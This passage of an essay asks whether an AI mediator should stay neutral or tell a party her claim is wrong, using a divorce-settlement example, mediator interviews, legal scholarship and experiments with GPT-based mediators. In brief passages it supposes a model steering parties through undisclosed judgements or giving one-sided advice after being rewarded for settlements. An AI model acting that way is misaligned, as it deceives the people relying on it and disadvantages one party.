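But charity applies to a person's beliefs as a whole, so Maya could still be badly wrong about this one. It also relies on the interpreter's own standards of what is sensible. A mediator that recognises financial motives more readily than hurt might "charitably" conclude that Maya is bargaining. In the terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, charity is one more assumption that the mediator uses to interpret her behaviour. It is probably a better starting assumption than suspicion, which would give the mediator less reason to ask her what she meant.

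### What working mediators say

*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and 5 in the United Arab Emirates. They had between 1 and 38 years of experience, averaging 13.6. In interviews of about an hour each, they described how they run a case, what makes it difficult and where AI might help. The researchers looked for themes across the transcripts and then sketched three AI agents, which they did not build or test.

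The mediators described three recurring difficulties. They do a lot of work that nobody sees, including managing everyone's emotions, their own included. They often have to improvise because their training, typically about 40 hours in the United States, doesn't cover what happens in mediation sessions. They also have to steer people over whom they have no authority.

Omar, one of the 21 mediators, said, "The mediator's job is not to decide." Sophie, a divorce mediator, thought pushing a couple towards agreement would be overstepping. Several judged their success more by whether the parties could talk civilly afterwards than by whether they signed anything. Divorce and workplace mediators mostly held back, but those who handled business disputes and small claims were often more directive. Eleven of the 21 described checking parties' expectations against reality, and six made recommendations.

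Sophie also said that people sometimes overestimate how well they would do in court. As a mediator she can't tell them so, but she hoped an AI could give them a probability. Sixteen of the 21 were interested in an AI co-mediator to help with this kind of reality testing. So some mediators may withhold a blunt opinion because they would lose the parties' trust, not because they think nobody should give one. Having an AI give the opinion is risky if the parties take it as objective. Another mediator, Lina, recalled a case in which an AI suggested a settlement figure, the parties fixed on it, and the talks stalled. The Virginia Judicial System advises mediators not to assume that AI output is neutral.

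In the study's most vivid case for restraint, a mediator named Caleb was working at a school with Central American and Armenian students who often fought each other. He brought in a junior co-mediator, Jose, who shared a language and background with the Central American group. Jose chatted with them in Spanish slang, got caught up in the emotion, and began to scold them, telling them they shouldn't say such things and that they knew what they had done was wrong. The Armenian students withdrew, and the mediation stalled.

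Oddly, the students who left were the ones Jose hadn't scolded. They may have felt that he had a special relationship with the other group, whether he was joking with them or telling them off. They may also have expected to be scolded next. The slang and the scolding came close together, so we can't tell which made the students leave, and the story rests on Caleb's memory alone. Still, it suggests that a mediator who tells Maya off may lose Tom's trust as well as hers.

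### A restrained model, turn by turn

A transformative mediator has a few tools, which USPS lists as reflecting what people say, summarising, checking in with them and asking open-ended questions. Suppose an AI mediator uses these tools in a live chat with both parties.

Tom begins, "I've offered her ten thousand more than half the house is worth, and she won't even discuss it. It's irrational." The model restates his offer and his wish to settle, but leaves out his claim that her refusal is irrational: "You've offered more than half the value, Tom, and you'd like to settle this without a court. Maya, what matters to you as you think about the offer?" Asking Maya why she wouldn't accept would have implied that she should.

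Maya writes, "He left me with the mortgage for a year. Now he wants me to be grateful." The model replies, "You paid the mortgage alone for a year, and you don't think the offer reflects that. Have I understood you?" The question lets her correct the summary. The model does not say whether the payments should count.

While Maya is answering, Tom sends four messages in a row. The model comments only on what he did: "Tom, you've sent four messages since Maya began her reply. I'd like her to finish, and then I'll come back to you." Tom can check this against the screen. If the model had called him aggressive or controlling, he could have disputed that judgment.

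Then Tom asks, "You've seen the numbers. Which of us is being unreasonable?" The model answers, "I'm not going to judge that for either of you. You've each raised something the other hasn't answered yet: the mortgage payments and the cost of going to court. Which would you like to discuss first?" It would have to refuse Maya in the same way if she asked in caucus.

The model declines to give an opinion, but it doesn't claim to have none. The Model Standards forbid a mediator from knowingly misrepresenting a material fact or circumstance. If the model has in effect reached a view of Maya, "I have no opinion" would be untrue.

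An AI mediator should take as much care with its summaries as with its refusals. "Tom has offered 210,000, but Maya feels hurt" presents his side as a fact and hers as a mood, even though it sounds neutral. "Tom has offered 210,000, and Maya has paid a year of the mortgage alone" presents both sides as facts.

### Can a mediator be neutral?

The law professor Carol Izumi, in *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality* (2010), describes a small-claims mediation she watched in Michigan. A carpet cleaner wanted the remaining $500 of his fee from a couple whose flooded basement had not dried out. He said they had shut the basement door against his instructions. The husband said they had kept it open except briefly while preparing food. The cleaner was white and calm, and the husband was of Asian descent, spoke with an accent and was angry.

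The two mediators used a facilitative style, yet when they conferred alone, they remarked that the couple had failed to keep the door open. They did not explore the point in their private meetings with each side. The session ended without agreement in less than an hour. Izumi suspected that race had played a part. Three colleagues thought the case raised no problem of neutrality and attributed the result to poor skills, lack of time or an ordinary decision about whom to believe.

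On any of these explanations, the mediators made a judgement they never put to the couple. This is a serious problem for the restraint view. A mediator that keeps quiet can still have decided who is right. That opinion can affect which questions it asks, and the parties can't challenge it because they never hear it.

Izumi identifies four elements of neutrality: having no conflict of interest, running an even-handed process, not favouring a particular outcome, and being free of bias towards either party. Rules can go a long way towards securing the first three. She argues that freedom from bias is harder to achieve because stereotypes can influence people who sincerely reject them. She acknowledges that other scholars dispute how well the usual tests of unconscious bias predict discriminatory behaviour.

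Defenders of restraint can reply that a mediator with unreliable opinions should act on fewer of them. If the Michigan mediators had been evaluative, they might have told the couple to expect to lose. This reply seems right, but it means that restraint limits the harm from bias without making the mediator neutral. AFCC tells mediators to look for their own grounds of bias, to count something as a ground when in doubt, and then to disclose it or withdraw. An AI mediator may not be able to report its biases accurately, so its developer would need to check whether its questions and summaries favour one side, as well as whether it avoids giving verdicts.

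### When equal treatment helps the obstructive side

Restraint can also reward a party who bargains in bad faith. One of the imaginary agents Garcia Ayala and colleagues designed is a screen that displays each side's position and the "zone of possible agreement", the range of deals both sides would prefer to no deal. The idea came from Noah, a business mediator who had dealt with lawyers more interested in posturing than in settling. The designers hoped the screen would reveal an extreme demand as an outlier without anyone having to accuse the lawyer.

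The design could backfire. The agent can't tell a bluff from a real limit, so it would plot the lawyer's tactical demand as a genuine one, which would shrink the zone of possible agreement on the display. The mediator could then leave the display as it is and let it hurt the talks, or remove the lawyer's figure and visibly take sides.

If Maya and Tom care only about money, any price between 180,000 and 220,000 leaves both better off than a court sale. Suppose Tom hires a lawyer, who announces that Tom will never pay more than 150,000. If the model treats 150,000 as Tom's real limit, no price seems acceptable to both, and Maya may give up on a deal that Tom would accept.

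A restrained mediator has a partial answer. It can record 150,000 as a figure the lawyer gave, not as the most Tom would pay. It can ask each party what they would do if they reached no agreement. It can also address Tom directly, as Noah does when he turns from a company's lawyers to its chief executive. Garcia Ayala and colleagues suggest a narrower tool that answers specific "what if" questions, such as what happens if one side rejects the terms.

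None of this requires the mediator to call anyone unreasonable. But if the lawyer keeps repeating 150,000, the mediator must either say that the figure makes no sense given what a court sale would cost Tom, or let the talks fail. A strict transformative mediator would let them fail, and Maya and Tom would lose a combined 40,000 even though the mediator could have explained the loss to them.

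## The case for testing claims and saying what fails

When Tom's lawyer insists on 150,000, a candid mediator would point out that Maya has no reason to accept less than the 180,000 she would get from a court sale, and that Tom would also lose money if the talks failed. On the candour view, a mediator owes the parties this kind of correction, whichever of them is mistaken.

### Why silence can mislead

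Suppose Maya refuses an offer of 210,000 because she expects a judge to award her 230,000, when the real figure is 180,000. If the mediator knows this and keeps quiet, it protects a decision she doesn't know she is making, to take 180,000 instead of 210,000. *The Ethics of Mediation Evaluation* (Stark, 1997) concludes that "self-determination without knowledge is not deserving of the name". Stark, a law professor who trains student mediators, also quotes James Boskey's view that an agreement isn't truly voluntary if it rests on a factual misunderstanding the mediator could have corrected. Boskey was writing about agreements, but a refusal can rest on a misunderstanding too.

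Silence about a weak forecast can also mislead Tom. Suppose Maya says in joint session that the court will give her 230,000, Tom says 180,000, and the mediator replies that the parties see the court's likely decision differently. That is true, but both may conclude that the forecasts are about equally good. Maya becomes surer of her refusal, and Tom may raise his offer to avoid a very small risk. The mediator has tried to be even-handed by treating an unsound claim like a sound one. Stark thinks a mediator is impartial if it gives both parties the same access to information, even when the information helps one of them more.

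Many of Adri's users probably have nobody else to ask, though a defender of restraint would send Maya to a lawyer. Stark calls independent legal representation a "cruel illusion" for many people on low and middle incomes. In his main example, a tenant and a landlord are fighting over $450, and neither can realistically afford a lawyer. Adri is meant for disputes of about that size.

### Riskin's grid and its critics

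Much of the debate about candour uses terms from the law professor Leonard Riskin. *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (Riskin, 1996) classifies mediators on a grid that describes what they do without recommending it. One axis runs from facilitative to evaluative. The other runs from a narrow definition of the problem, such as who would win in court, to a broad one that includes the parties' wider interests. Stark explains that a narrow facilitative mediator asks the parties how strong their cases are, while a narrow evaluative mediator tells them and predicts the result.

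Predicting what a court would do can help the parties talk about more than the law. Gary Friedman, a divorce mediator with a broad facilitative style, routinely makes such predictions so that the law won't narrow the couple's thinking. If Maya heard that a court sale would leave her with 180,000, she and Tom might move on to what else she wants from him, such as an apology for the year of mortgage payments. Friedman also shows how poorly the labels fit, since evaluative mediators are known for predicting court outcomes. Wolters Kluwer's *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework* calls the facilitative and evaluative models very misleading, and notes that Riskin himself has criticised the framework.

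Other critics object to evaluation itself. *"Evaluative" Mediation Is an Oxymoron* (Kovach and Love, 1996) begins with a shipping company's multi-million-dollar dispute with a union. The company's chief lawyer travelled from New York to Florida wanting to settle. In joint session, the mediator, a federal magistrate, warned that the company had no chance of winning on appeal. The union stopped making concessions, and the lawyer left in disgust. Several years and hundreds of thousands of dollars later, the company won outright.

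Kovach and Love argue that a mediator's assessment invariably favours one side, and that parties who expect one will argue to the mediator instead of solving the problem together. This seems especially likely with an AI mediator, because a party who knows that the model will assess claims can spend the whole session writing to persuade it. They also point out that judges and arbitrators evaluate cases within a framework of legal and ethical standards that mediators lack. They want mediators to encourage the parties to assess their own options and get outside opinions.

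The shipping case is a strong argument against overconfident predictions, but a weaker one against candour. The magistrate presented a disputed legal question as settled, in front of the side the answer favoured. If the magistrate had told the company's lawyer privately that an appeal would probably fail, and why, the lawyer could have disagreed and kept negotiating.

The two camps disagree less about consent. Love (1997), in *The Top Ten Reasons Why Mediators Should Not Evaluate*, objects particularly to mediators who press parties to accept an opinion. In a later essay, Love suggests calling mediation plus evaluation a mixed process, so that people can choose it knowingly. Love and Cooley (2005), in *The Intersection of Evaluation by Mediators and Informed Consent*, consider what warnings parties should get before hearing a mediator's opinion. Stark also wants parties to be warned, including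 about the risk of ending up worse off than if they had gone straight to court.

### From a question to a verdict

A mediator can be candid in many ways. Stark describes a continuum, drawn up by Margaret Shaw, that runs from asking questions about a party's case to proposing a settlement. A mediator that suspects Maya is overestimating the court award could move along a similar range, starting with questions.

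The mildest thing the mediator can do is ask a question in caucus, such as "What do you expect to have after a court sale, and where does that figure come from?" The question commits the mediator to very little, and Maya's answer may show that she isn't relying on the court at all.

Some questions imply an opinion without stating it, which makes the opinion hard to argue with. In a caucus that Stark imagines, a student mediator asks the tenant whether she really feels that she has no risk, and the tenant asks what the mediator is saying. Asking Maya "Do you really think a judge would give you that?" would work the same way.

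Next, the mediator can ask for evidence. Maya might produce a letter from her lawyer, a ruling in a similar case, or nothing. The mediator should also ask Tom for evidence for his 180,000. It may then have to change its mind, because Maya could have a ruling it hadn't considered.

If Maya's evidence is weak, the mediator can estimate her chances. Suppose it thinks she has a 10% chance of getting 230,000 and will otherwise get 180,000. On average, she would get 0.1 × 230,000 + 0.9 × 180,000 = 185,000, which is 25,000 less than Tom's offer.

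The mediator can also work backwards from Tom's offer. If p is Maya's chance of getting 230,000, a court sale matches the offer on average when 180,000 + 50,000p = 210,000, so p = 60%. The mediator could tell her, "If you care only about the money, court makes sense if your chance of winning is better than 60%", and leave the estimate to her and her lawyer. The mediator's own estimate of 10% could be badly wrong, and the offer would still be better on average as long as the true chance was below 60%. If Maya dislikes risk, she would need an even better chance to prefer court, and neither calculation accounts for her grievance.

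The mediator could go further and tell both parties that the claim is wrong: "Nothing either of you has shown me supports an award of 230,000." This could stop Tom from overpaying out of fear of the court, but it could also weaken Maya's bargaining position. If Tom becomes certain that she would get only 180,000 without a deal, he may cut his offer to 185,000. The mediator could tell only Maya, but Stark thinks both parties should get the same information. As a compromise, the mediator could give both the same account of what a court would probably do, without revealing that Maya believed something else.

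Proposing a settlement goes further, because the facts don't determine a price between 180,000 and 220,000. Splitting the gain equally gives 200,000, which is less than Tom has already offered. Adding something for the mortgage payments gives a higher figure, but it requires the mediator to take a position on what Tom owes her.

The mediator could go further than all of these and tell Maya that she is being irrational. Shaw's continuum doesn't include that step, and people who favour candour usually don't recommend it either.

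### Why candour usually stops before "irrational"

Once Maya learns that a court sale would probably leave her with 180,000, she has the fact she was missing. Telling her it was irrational to expect more adds nothing she can use. She can ask a lawyer to check the 180,000, but she has no comparable way to check whether she is irrational.

The verdict would also go beyond the evidence. Maya may have got her false belief from a careless lawyer. If she isn't mistaken about the court, then by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem her behaviour alone can't show whether she refuses because of a bias or a goal. And if the mediator gave the verdict in front of Tom, Tom could quote it against her for the rest of the talks.

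The caucus Stark imagines shows how blunt a mediator can be without telling a party that she is being unreasonable. The tenant begins by saying she won't take less than $450. The student mediators tell her that the case is one person's word against another's, that she runs a considerable risk of losing, and that about $250 would be a fair result.

Candour is less useful when there is no claim left to test. Suppose Maya accepts that a court sale would leave her with 180,000 and still refuses an offer of 210,000. The mediator can say that money doesn't seem to explain her refusal, and ask what does. If she answers that she won't let Tom keep the house, the mediator has no false claim to correct.

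### Judgements the mediator keeps to itself

Stark worries most that evaluative mediators give "stunted" advice, telling parties what is weak in their cases but sometimes not what is strong, because hearing about weaknesses brings people closer to settling. In his example, a landlord returned part of a tenant's deposit after 34 days, when the law allowed him 30. The penalty for lateness is double the deposit, but the tenant didn't know this and hadn't claimed it. She could raise her claim from $450 to $1,350 by withdrawing it and paying $30 to file again.

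Stark suspects that many mediators would warn the landlord about this in caucus and say nothing to the tenant. He thinks they should tell her, even if she then refuses to settle, though he admits he may not always have the courage to do it. An AI mediator would make the same mistake with Maya if it corrected her 230,000 but didn't mention that a judge might repay her a smaller sum for the mortgage. A developer who rewarded a model for settlements could easily teach it to do this.

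A mediator may also act on a judgement without telling anyone. It might decide that Maya's expectations are the obstacle, then ask her all the hard questions and Tom only about dates. The mediators Izumi watched in Michigan did something similar to the couple with the flooded basement.

Honesty is a reason not to steer people this way. The American Arbitration Association notes that the professional rule against dishonesty, deceit and misrepresentation covers lawyers acting as neutrals as well as advocates. The rule doesn't bind language models, and a question chosen for its effect isn't obviously a misrepresentation. But the New York State Bar Association expects parties to place extra trust in a neutral person, and they may place the same trust in a model presented to them as neutral.

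A mediator can't announce every passing impression, though, because it will form dozens, many of them wrong, and hearing them all would wreck the talks. A sensible rule would be to disclose a judgement once it starts to affect how the mediator treats someone. If the mediator is pressing Maya because it doubts the 230,000, it can tell her, "I'm asking about this because I don't think a court would award that much. Have I missed something?" and give her a chance to argue back.

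Confidentiality sometimes rules this out. Suppose Maya admits in caucus that she would take 205,000 and is holding out for more. If the mediator hints to Tom that his offer is high enough, it has used her confidence against her. If Tom asks whether she is really prepared to go to court, the mediator can't tell him what it knows, and it would be lying if it said it had no idea. It can say it never comments on what the other party would accept. That works only if it gives the same answer when it has nothing to hide, since otherwise the refusal would be a clue.

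Public correction can also make a party lose face. If the mediator tells Maya in front of Tom that she is wrong, changing her mind will look like a defeat. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) cites an analysis of online disputes by Brett and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to resolve their dispute when one attacked the other's face with negative emotions. A polite correction from a mediator is much milder, so this finding only indirectly supports raising the error in caucus.

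Stark, drawing on the mediator Marjorie Corman Aaron, notes that people resist bad news less in private, where the mediator can also be more sympathetic. But in private meetings, a mediator might tell each side that its case is lousy in order to get a deal. The developer of an AI mediator could check for this by comparing what the model told each party about the same legal question.

### An experiment with GPT-5 as mediator

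Hale and Gratch tested an AI mediator in live disputes. They recruited 164 people online to each play a seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey. The buyer wants a refund, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, always played the buyer. GPT-5 mediated 55 of the disputes, novice human mediators recruited online mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

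The human and AI mediators had nearly the same instructions. They were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, and to step in if, for example, the parties became hostile, got stuck or misunderstood each other. Another reason to step in was "unreasonable demands", meaning demands the other party can't possibly meet. The mediators were therefore allowed to judge a demand, though by a narrower standard than fairness.

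In the AI version, a smaller GPT-5 model read each message and rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the score was above 7, the full model wrote to the parties. The sellers received that message without the score, so the system acted on an undisclosed judgement, though a fairly harmless one.

GPT-4.1 then rated the emotion in the sellers' messages on a scale from 0 to 1. Average negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. It didn't fall significantly after human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages, but the change did not differ significantly between the three groups. These scores are rough, since people's own ratings agreed moderately with GPT-4.1's on anger and compassion, but hardly at all on fear and sadness.

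The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. For example, it asked whether the buyer would post a brief apology if the seller took down the review and gave 20% store credit. A typical human mediator told the parties that both would have to compromise. The AI also asked people to back up their claims more often than the human mediators did. Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may be evaluative mediators by default.

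To measure joint gains, Hale and Gratch had each seller divide 100 points among the issues by importance and gave the AI buyer a fixed set of points. Two parties who care about different things can both gain by trading. As the scope for such trades grew, the parties' combined scores improved more with the AI mediator than with the human ones, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The same pattern was significant for the sellers' scores (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's. The mediators could see both sides' points, whereas a real mediator would have to work out what each party cared about.

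The parties failed to agree in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, but differences of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.53). The experiment therefore didn't show that the AI mediator led to more agreements, which would have been the clearest sign of success.

The experiment also can't show what happens when a mediator judges a party unreasonable, because all the mediators had the instruction about unreasonable demands and Hale and Gratch don't report separately on the cases where a mediator acted on it. The AI's messages also did about three things each on average, such as suggesting a trade and asking for evidence, while the human mediators' messages did about one. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to keep the rest of the mediator's messages the same and vary only whether it challenged a claim or criticised the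 person who made it.

### Earlier experiments

Two earlier studies used the same jersey dispute. In the first, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 read past disputes between two people and rate how much each exchange needed a mediator. The average rating was 5.5 out of 10 for disputes that ended without agreement and 3.2 for those that ended with one. When 106 people compared the model's interventions with those of untrained humans, 71 preferred the model's.

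In the second study, novice human mediators took part in 98 live disputes, and the researchers later asked GPT-4o what it would have done. In the half of the disputes where the human's timing was closest to the model's, 11% failed, compared with 29% in the other half, though the overall link between timing and failure wasn't quite statistically significant. Disputes were significantly less likely to fail when the human intervened for the same kinds of reasons as the model. "Unreasonable demands" was one of those reasons, but the researchers didn't analyse it separately. No disputant in either study dealt with an AI mediator directly.

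Tan, Westermann and colleagues came a little closer to testing the effect of blame in *Robots in the Middle* (2024). They wrote 50 short disputes, and GPT-4o and people untrained in mediation each drafted a mediator's message for every dispute. In blind comparisons, evaluators, also untrained, preferred GPT-4o's message in 60% of cases and rated it at least as good in 84%. The human writers often proposed very specific solutions or even said who was at fault, and the evaluators rated those messages lower.

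In one dispute, B refuses to take an embarrassing picture of A off social media. The human mediator told B to delete it because keeping it up without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post another picture that they both found funny, and the evaluator preferred GPT-4o's suggestion.

This is some evidence that onlookers dislike a mediator who assigns blame. But the disputes were invented and ended with the mediator's message, so no one could see which reply would have worked better. The evaluators also found GPT-4o's writing smoother, which may have affected their ratings. If the human was right about the law, the friendlier reply left A unaware of a legal right.

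None of these experiments isolates the effect of judging a party unreasonable. They give some reason to think models can calm people down and suggest good trades, but they don't settle whether a mediator should tell Maya that her claim is wrong.

### Will people defer to the machine?

If an AI mediator tells Maya she has a 10% chance, she may accept the figure simply because a machine produced it. Hale and colleagues cite a review by Passi and Vorvoreanu that describes such over-reliance. People may favour automatically generated results and keep relying on a system that did well at first, even if it fails later. Explanations can also cause over-reliance. This is a difficulty for the candour view, in which the mediator gives reasons so that people can judge its estimate for themselves. Hale and colleagues raise these risks for mediation but did not test them.

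In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the AI mediator intervened about seven times per dispute, and nearly half the disputes still ended without agreement. So people don't seem to do whatever a mediator suggests. But the AI buyer may have walked away from some of those disputes, and the sellers apparently learned only afterwards that the mediator was an AI. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people treat an estimate they know came from a machine.

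A mediator can make Maya less likely to defer to it by asking for her own estimate first, saying what would change its mind, and giving her the 60% threshold to discuss with someone else. Refusing to give any estimate may not help much, because she can ask an ordinary chatbot that evening, which will have only her side of the story.

### Will a suggested number anchor the talks?

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. If the last digits of people's social security numbers can change what they will pay for chocolate, a settlement figure from a supposedly neutral model can probably change what the parties will accept.

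The evidence from mediation itself is anecdotal. In Myer Sankary's lease dispute, the parties settled close to ChatGPT's figure, but they hadn't seen it, so it could have influenced them only through him. In the case Lina described, the parties fixed on an AI's figure and the talks stalled, which looks more like anchoring. The magistrate's prediction in the shipping case also hardened the union's position, although it wasn't a price.

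Maya and Tom would have anchors even without a figure from the mediator, since Tom has offered 210,000 and Maya expects 230,000 from the court. A well-supported estimate of 180,000 might pull her away from a worse number. Anchoring is more troubling when the mediator proposes a price, because that price could decide who gets most of the gain from a deal. Since Adri makes the first proposal, the model sets the anchor. A more cautious AI mediator would explain what a court would probably do, give a range where it was unsure, and let Maya and Tom name the first prices.

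## The case for stepping in to protect a party

Suppose Maya changes her mind and agrees to sell Tom her half of the house for 90,000. The mediator tells her that a court sale would leave her with 180,000. She says she knows and asks where to sign. More information won't help her, but most people would want the mediator to find out why she changed her mind before it draws up the agreement.

She might be on strong painkillers and unable to keep track of the figures, or Tom might have threatened her. Or she may have decided that 90,000 today is better than 180,000 after months of dealing with him. In the first two cases, self-determination is itself a reason to step in, because she would be signing without being able to choose freely. The mediator may also be the only outsider who sees the terms before they bind her.

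Some mediators step in because the terms would ruin one party. Stephen, a mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, recalled a divorce in which "the husband wanted the wife on the street". He tried to change the husband's mind until the couple reached an agreement Stephen considered fair.

### When a party can't make the decision

England and Wales have a clear legal test for whether someone can make a decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, everyone is assumed to have capacity until someone establishes otherwise. A person lacks it if she can't do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. The cause must be an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain, such as dementia or a head injury, so fear of Tom would not be enough by itself.

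Helpers must first take all practicable steps to let Maya decide for herself. An unwise decision doesn't prove incapacity. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, someone with the necessary ability has the right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions". So if Maya turns down 210,000 because she can't stand Tom keeping the house, and she can explain what she is giving up, she has capacity even if everyone thinks her choice is foolish.

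A mediator could still let its own values affect how it applies the words "use or weigh". If it thinks a grievance can't be worth 50,000, it may conclude that Maya is failing to weigh the money. But the test is whether she can take the money into account, and she can do that while still caring more about the house.

Capacity also depends on the decision and when it is made. Coventry City Council's guide, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, says that people can lose capacity temporarily. While on painkillers, Maya might be able to choose a date for the next session but not decide to sell her home, and a week later she might be able to do both. Mind's guide of the same name explains that friends and family can assess capacity for everyday matters, while harder decisions may need a health professional. An AI mediator is not a friend, relative or health professional, but it can notice that Maya has asked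 the same question four times, put the figures in a short list, and ask both parties to describe the deal in their own words. If Maya still can't do so, she needs someone qualified to assess her.

### When a party isn't free to refuse

Coercion is different from irrationality, because a coerced person may be reasoning well. If Tom has threatened to hurt Maya unless she signs, accepting 90,000 may be her best choice. A mediator that checked only whether her decision was rational would miss the coercion.

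The hardest cases involve violence between partners. Opponents of mediation in these cases argue that the difference in power undermines the legitimacy of the process, according to *Addressing Domestic Violence in Mediation* (2021). The Michigan Supreme Court's *Domestic Violence Screening Protocol for Mediators of Domestic Relations Conflicts* (2023) sets a presumption against mediating where domestic violence exists. Supporters of mediation argue that automatic exclusion wrongly assumes that no victim can promote her own interests, according to *Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation* (Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2011).

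A randomised trial in Washington, D.C. studied separating parents who reported high levels of violence. It sent 67 cases back to court, 64 to shuttle mediation, in which the mediator moves between parents in separate rooms, and 65 to video mediation. *Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution* reports that parents felt safer in mediation than in court, and that the court cases took three times as long. Video cases were half as likely as shuttle cases to end in agreement.

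In a follow-up a year later, Holtzworth-Munroe, Applegate and colleagues (2021), in *Intimate Partner Violence and Family Dispute Resolution*, found that the advantage had largely gone, with no significant difference between mediation and court in continuing violence, conflict or satisfaction. The trial gives some support to mediating these cases, but both parents had to be willing, and trained staff ran the sessions under strong safety protocols. An unsupervised chatbot has no comparable safeguards, and it can't tell whether Tom is standing behind Maya while she types.

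### What the mediator can do

A mediator with no power to impose a result can still slow down, suggest that a party seek advice, call in a human, suspend the talks or end them. The North Dakota Courts expect family mediators to tell participants in advance when the mediator may suspend or end a mediation, and that participants may do so at any time. The table lists suggested grounds for each step. The milder steps need little evidence because they do little harm if the mediator is wrong.

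| Action | What would justify it | Cost if the mediator is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | Confusion, exhaustion or a sudden large concession | A short delay |
| Suggest independent advice | Terms far worse than the party's disagreement point, or a right she may not know about | Some time and money |
| Bring in a human | Any sign of a threat, or confusion that continues after simpler explanations | Some loss of privacy |
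| Suspend the mediation | Good reason to think a party can't take part freely or competently today | A longer delay, which may suit the other side |
| End the mediation | Danger that safeguards can't control, or a party who can't decide even with help | The loss of a deal she may have wanted |

Maya's agreement to take 90,000 would justify the first two steps at once. If she then said privately that Tom had threatened her, the mediator should bring in a human. It shouldn't ask about threats where Tom can read the question, since that could put her in danger. A developer could build in a day's pause before every signature, so that Tom wouldn't take a pause to check on Maya as a sign that the mediator suspected him.

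None of these steps gives Maya's wishes less weight. Suppose the mediator privately decides that she is too upset to know what she wants, and drafts proposals as if she cared half as much about the house as she says. This wouldn't stop Tom from threatening her, if he is doing so, or clear up any confusion she has. It would also shift the terms in Tom's favour, and she couldn't object because she wouldn't know.

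### How well screening works

To protect someone from a violent partner, a mediator first has to find out about the violence. Ballard and colleagues tested whether mediators at two clinics in Indiana did so. The mediators, mostly law students with training in partner violence, checked court records, asked about past conflict and nearly always spoke to each parent alone. In 30 of the 61 cases, the parents also filled in a confidential questionnaire about specific acts, such as pushing or choking. The mediators never saw the completed questionnaires.

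At least one parent reported physical violence in 20 of those 30 cases. The mediators reported no violence in 11 of the 20, were unsure about three and clearly identified it in six. They weren't significantly more likely to notice more severe and frequent violence, though the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

People report more partner violence when they are asked about specific acts. Rossi, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of Intimate Partner Violence and Recommendation for Joint Family Mediation*, randomly assigned cases involving 741 people to one of two screening interviews. When staff asked whether there had been "violence in your relationship", 39% of people said yes. When staff asked about ten specific acts, such as slapping or kicking, 55% reported at least one. The specific interview also put 53% of cases in the high-risk group, compared with 26%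 for the general one. Part of that gap may come from the specific interview's broader questions about injury and fear.

But staff kept about four in ten high-risk cases out of joint mediation, whichever interview they had used. The specific questions therefore protected more people mainly by identifying more high-risk cases. Fear of the other party explained their decisions better than reports of violence, injury or weapons did.

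An AI mediator could ask everyone the specific questions in private and without embarrassment, but it is less clear whether it would interpret the answers well. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 475 Reddit posts about relationships and asked whether each described partner violence. They rewrote every post so that it appeared with each combination of male and female victim and perpetrator. Depending on the model and the combination, the models classified between 12% and 40% of the posts as describing violence. All four were less likely to detect violence against a man when the perpetrator was a woman. No expert had labelled the posts, so the study can't show which model was most accurate, but rates that differ this much can't all be right.

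A model can also recognise controlling behaviour and still assist it. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested seven models with a message from a woman whose boyfriend wanted to track her location. She asked for help writing a letter apologising for refusing and promising to comply. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter in any of nine languages. The other five models often did, and refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. In one reply, Gemini 3.5 Flash called the boyfriend's argument manipulation, then drafted a letter in which she agreed to the tracking. An AI mediator would make a similar mistake if it warned Maya about a clause and then wrote it into the agreement.

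The boyfriend's excuse also affected how often the models refused. They refused more often when he claimed to be protecting her than when he spoke only of love. They treated him with no more suspicion when he said that an ex had cheated on him. A mediator would hear that kind of story from the man himself, and it might be true.

### The agent that stops the mediation

Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined a screening agent for such cases. It would interview each party privately, study legal records and intake forms, and look for signs of danger in people's voices, faces and hesitations. It would keep watching during the mediation and tell the mediators to stop if the risk passed a set threshold. They were mainly interested in how the agent could go wrong.

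An AI mediator could misread both people in an abusive relationship, because an abuser may come across as calm and rational and a traumatised victim as incoherent or hostile. In one illustration, one party stammers that she is scared and wants out, while the other calmly calls his partner a narcissist who is playing the victim. An agent that scored composure could mark the victim as unstable and the abuser as cooperative. Human mediators can also miss abuse. Ivy, a mediator in the study, thought a half-hour session had gone well until the husband wrote to tell her that his wife was verbally abusive.

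Even if the agent is right about the abuse, it could do harm by automatically stopping the mediation. Ana, a divorce mediator, sometimes accepts cases with signs of domestic violence if the affected party clearly wants to go ahead and Ana thinks it can be done safely. She described clients who knowingly give up money they could win in court because a long case would keep them married to the abuser. The mediators Leo, Ethan and Sophie also take such cases when they think mediation will help the victim. An automatic stop would prevent clients like Ana's from leaving the marriage in the way they had chosen.

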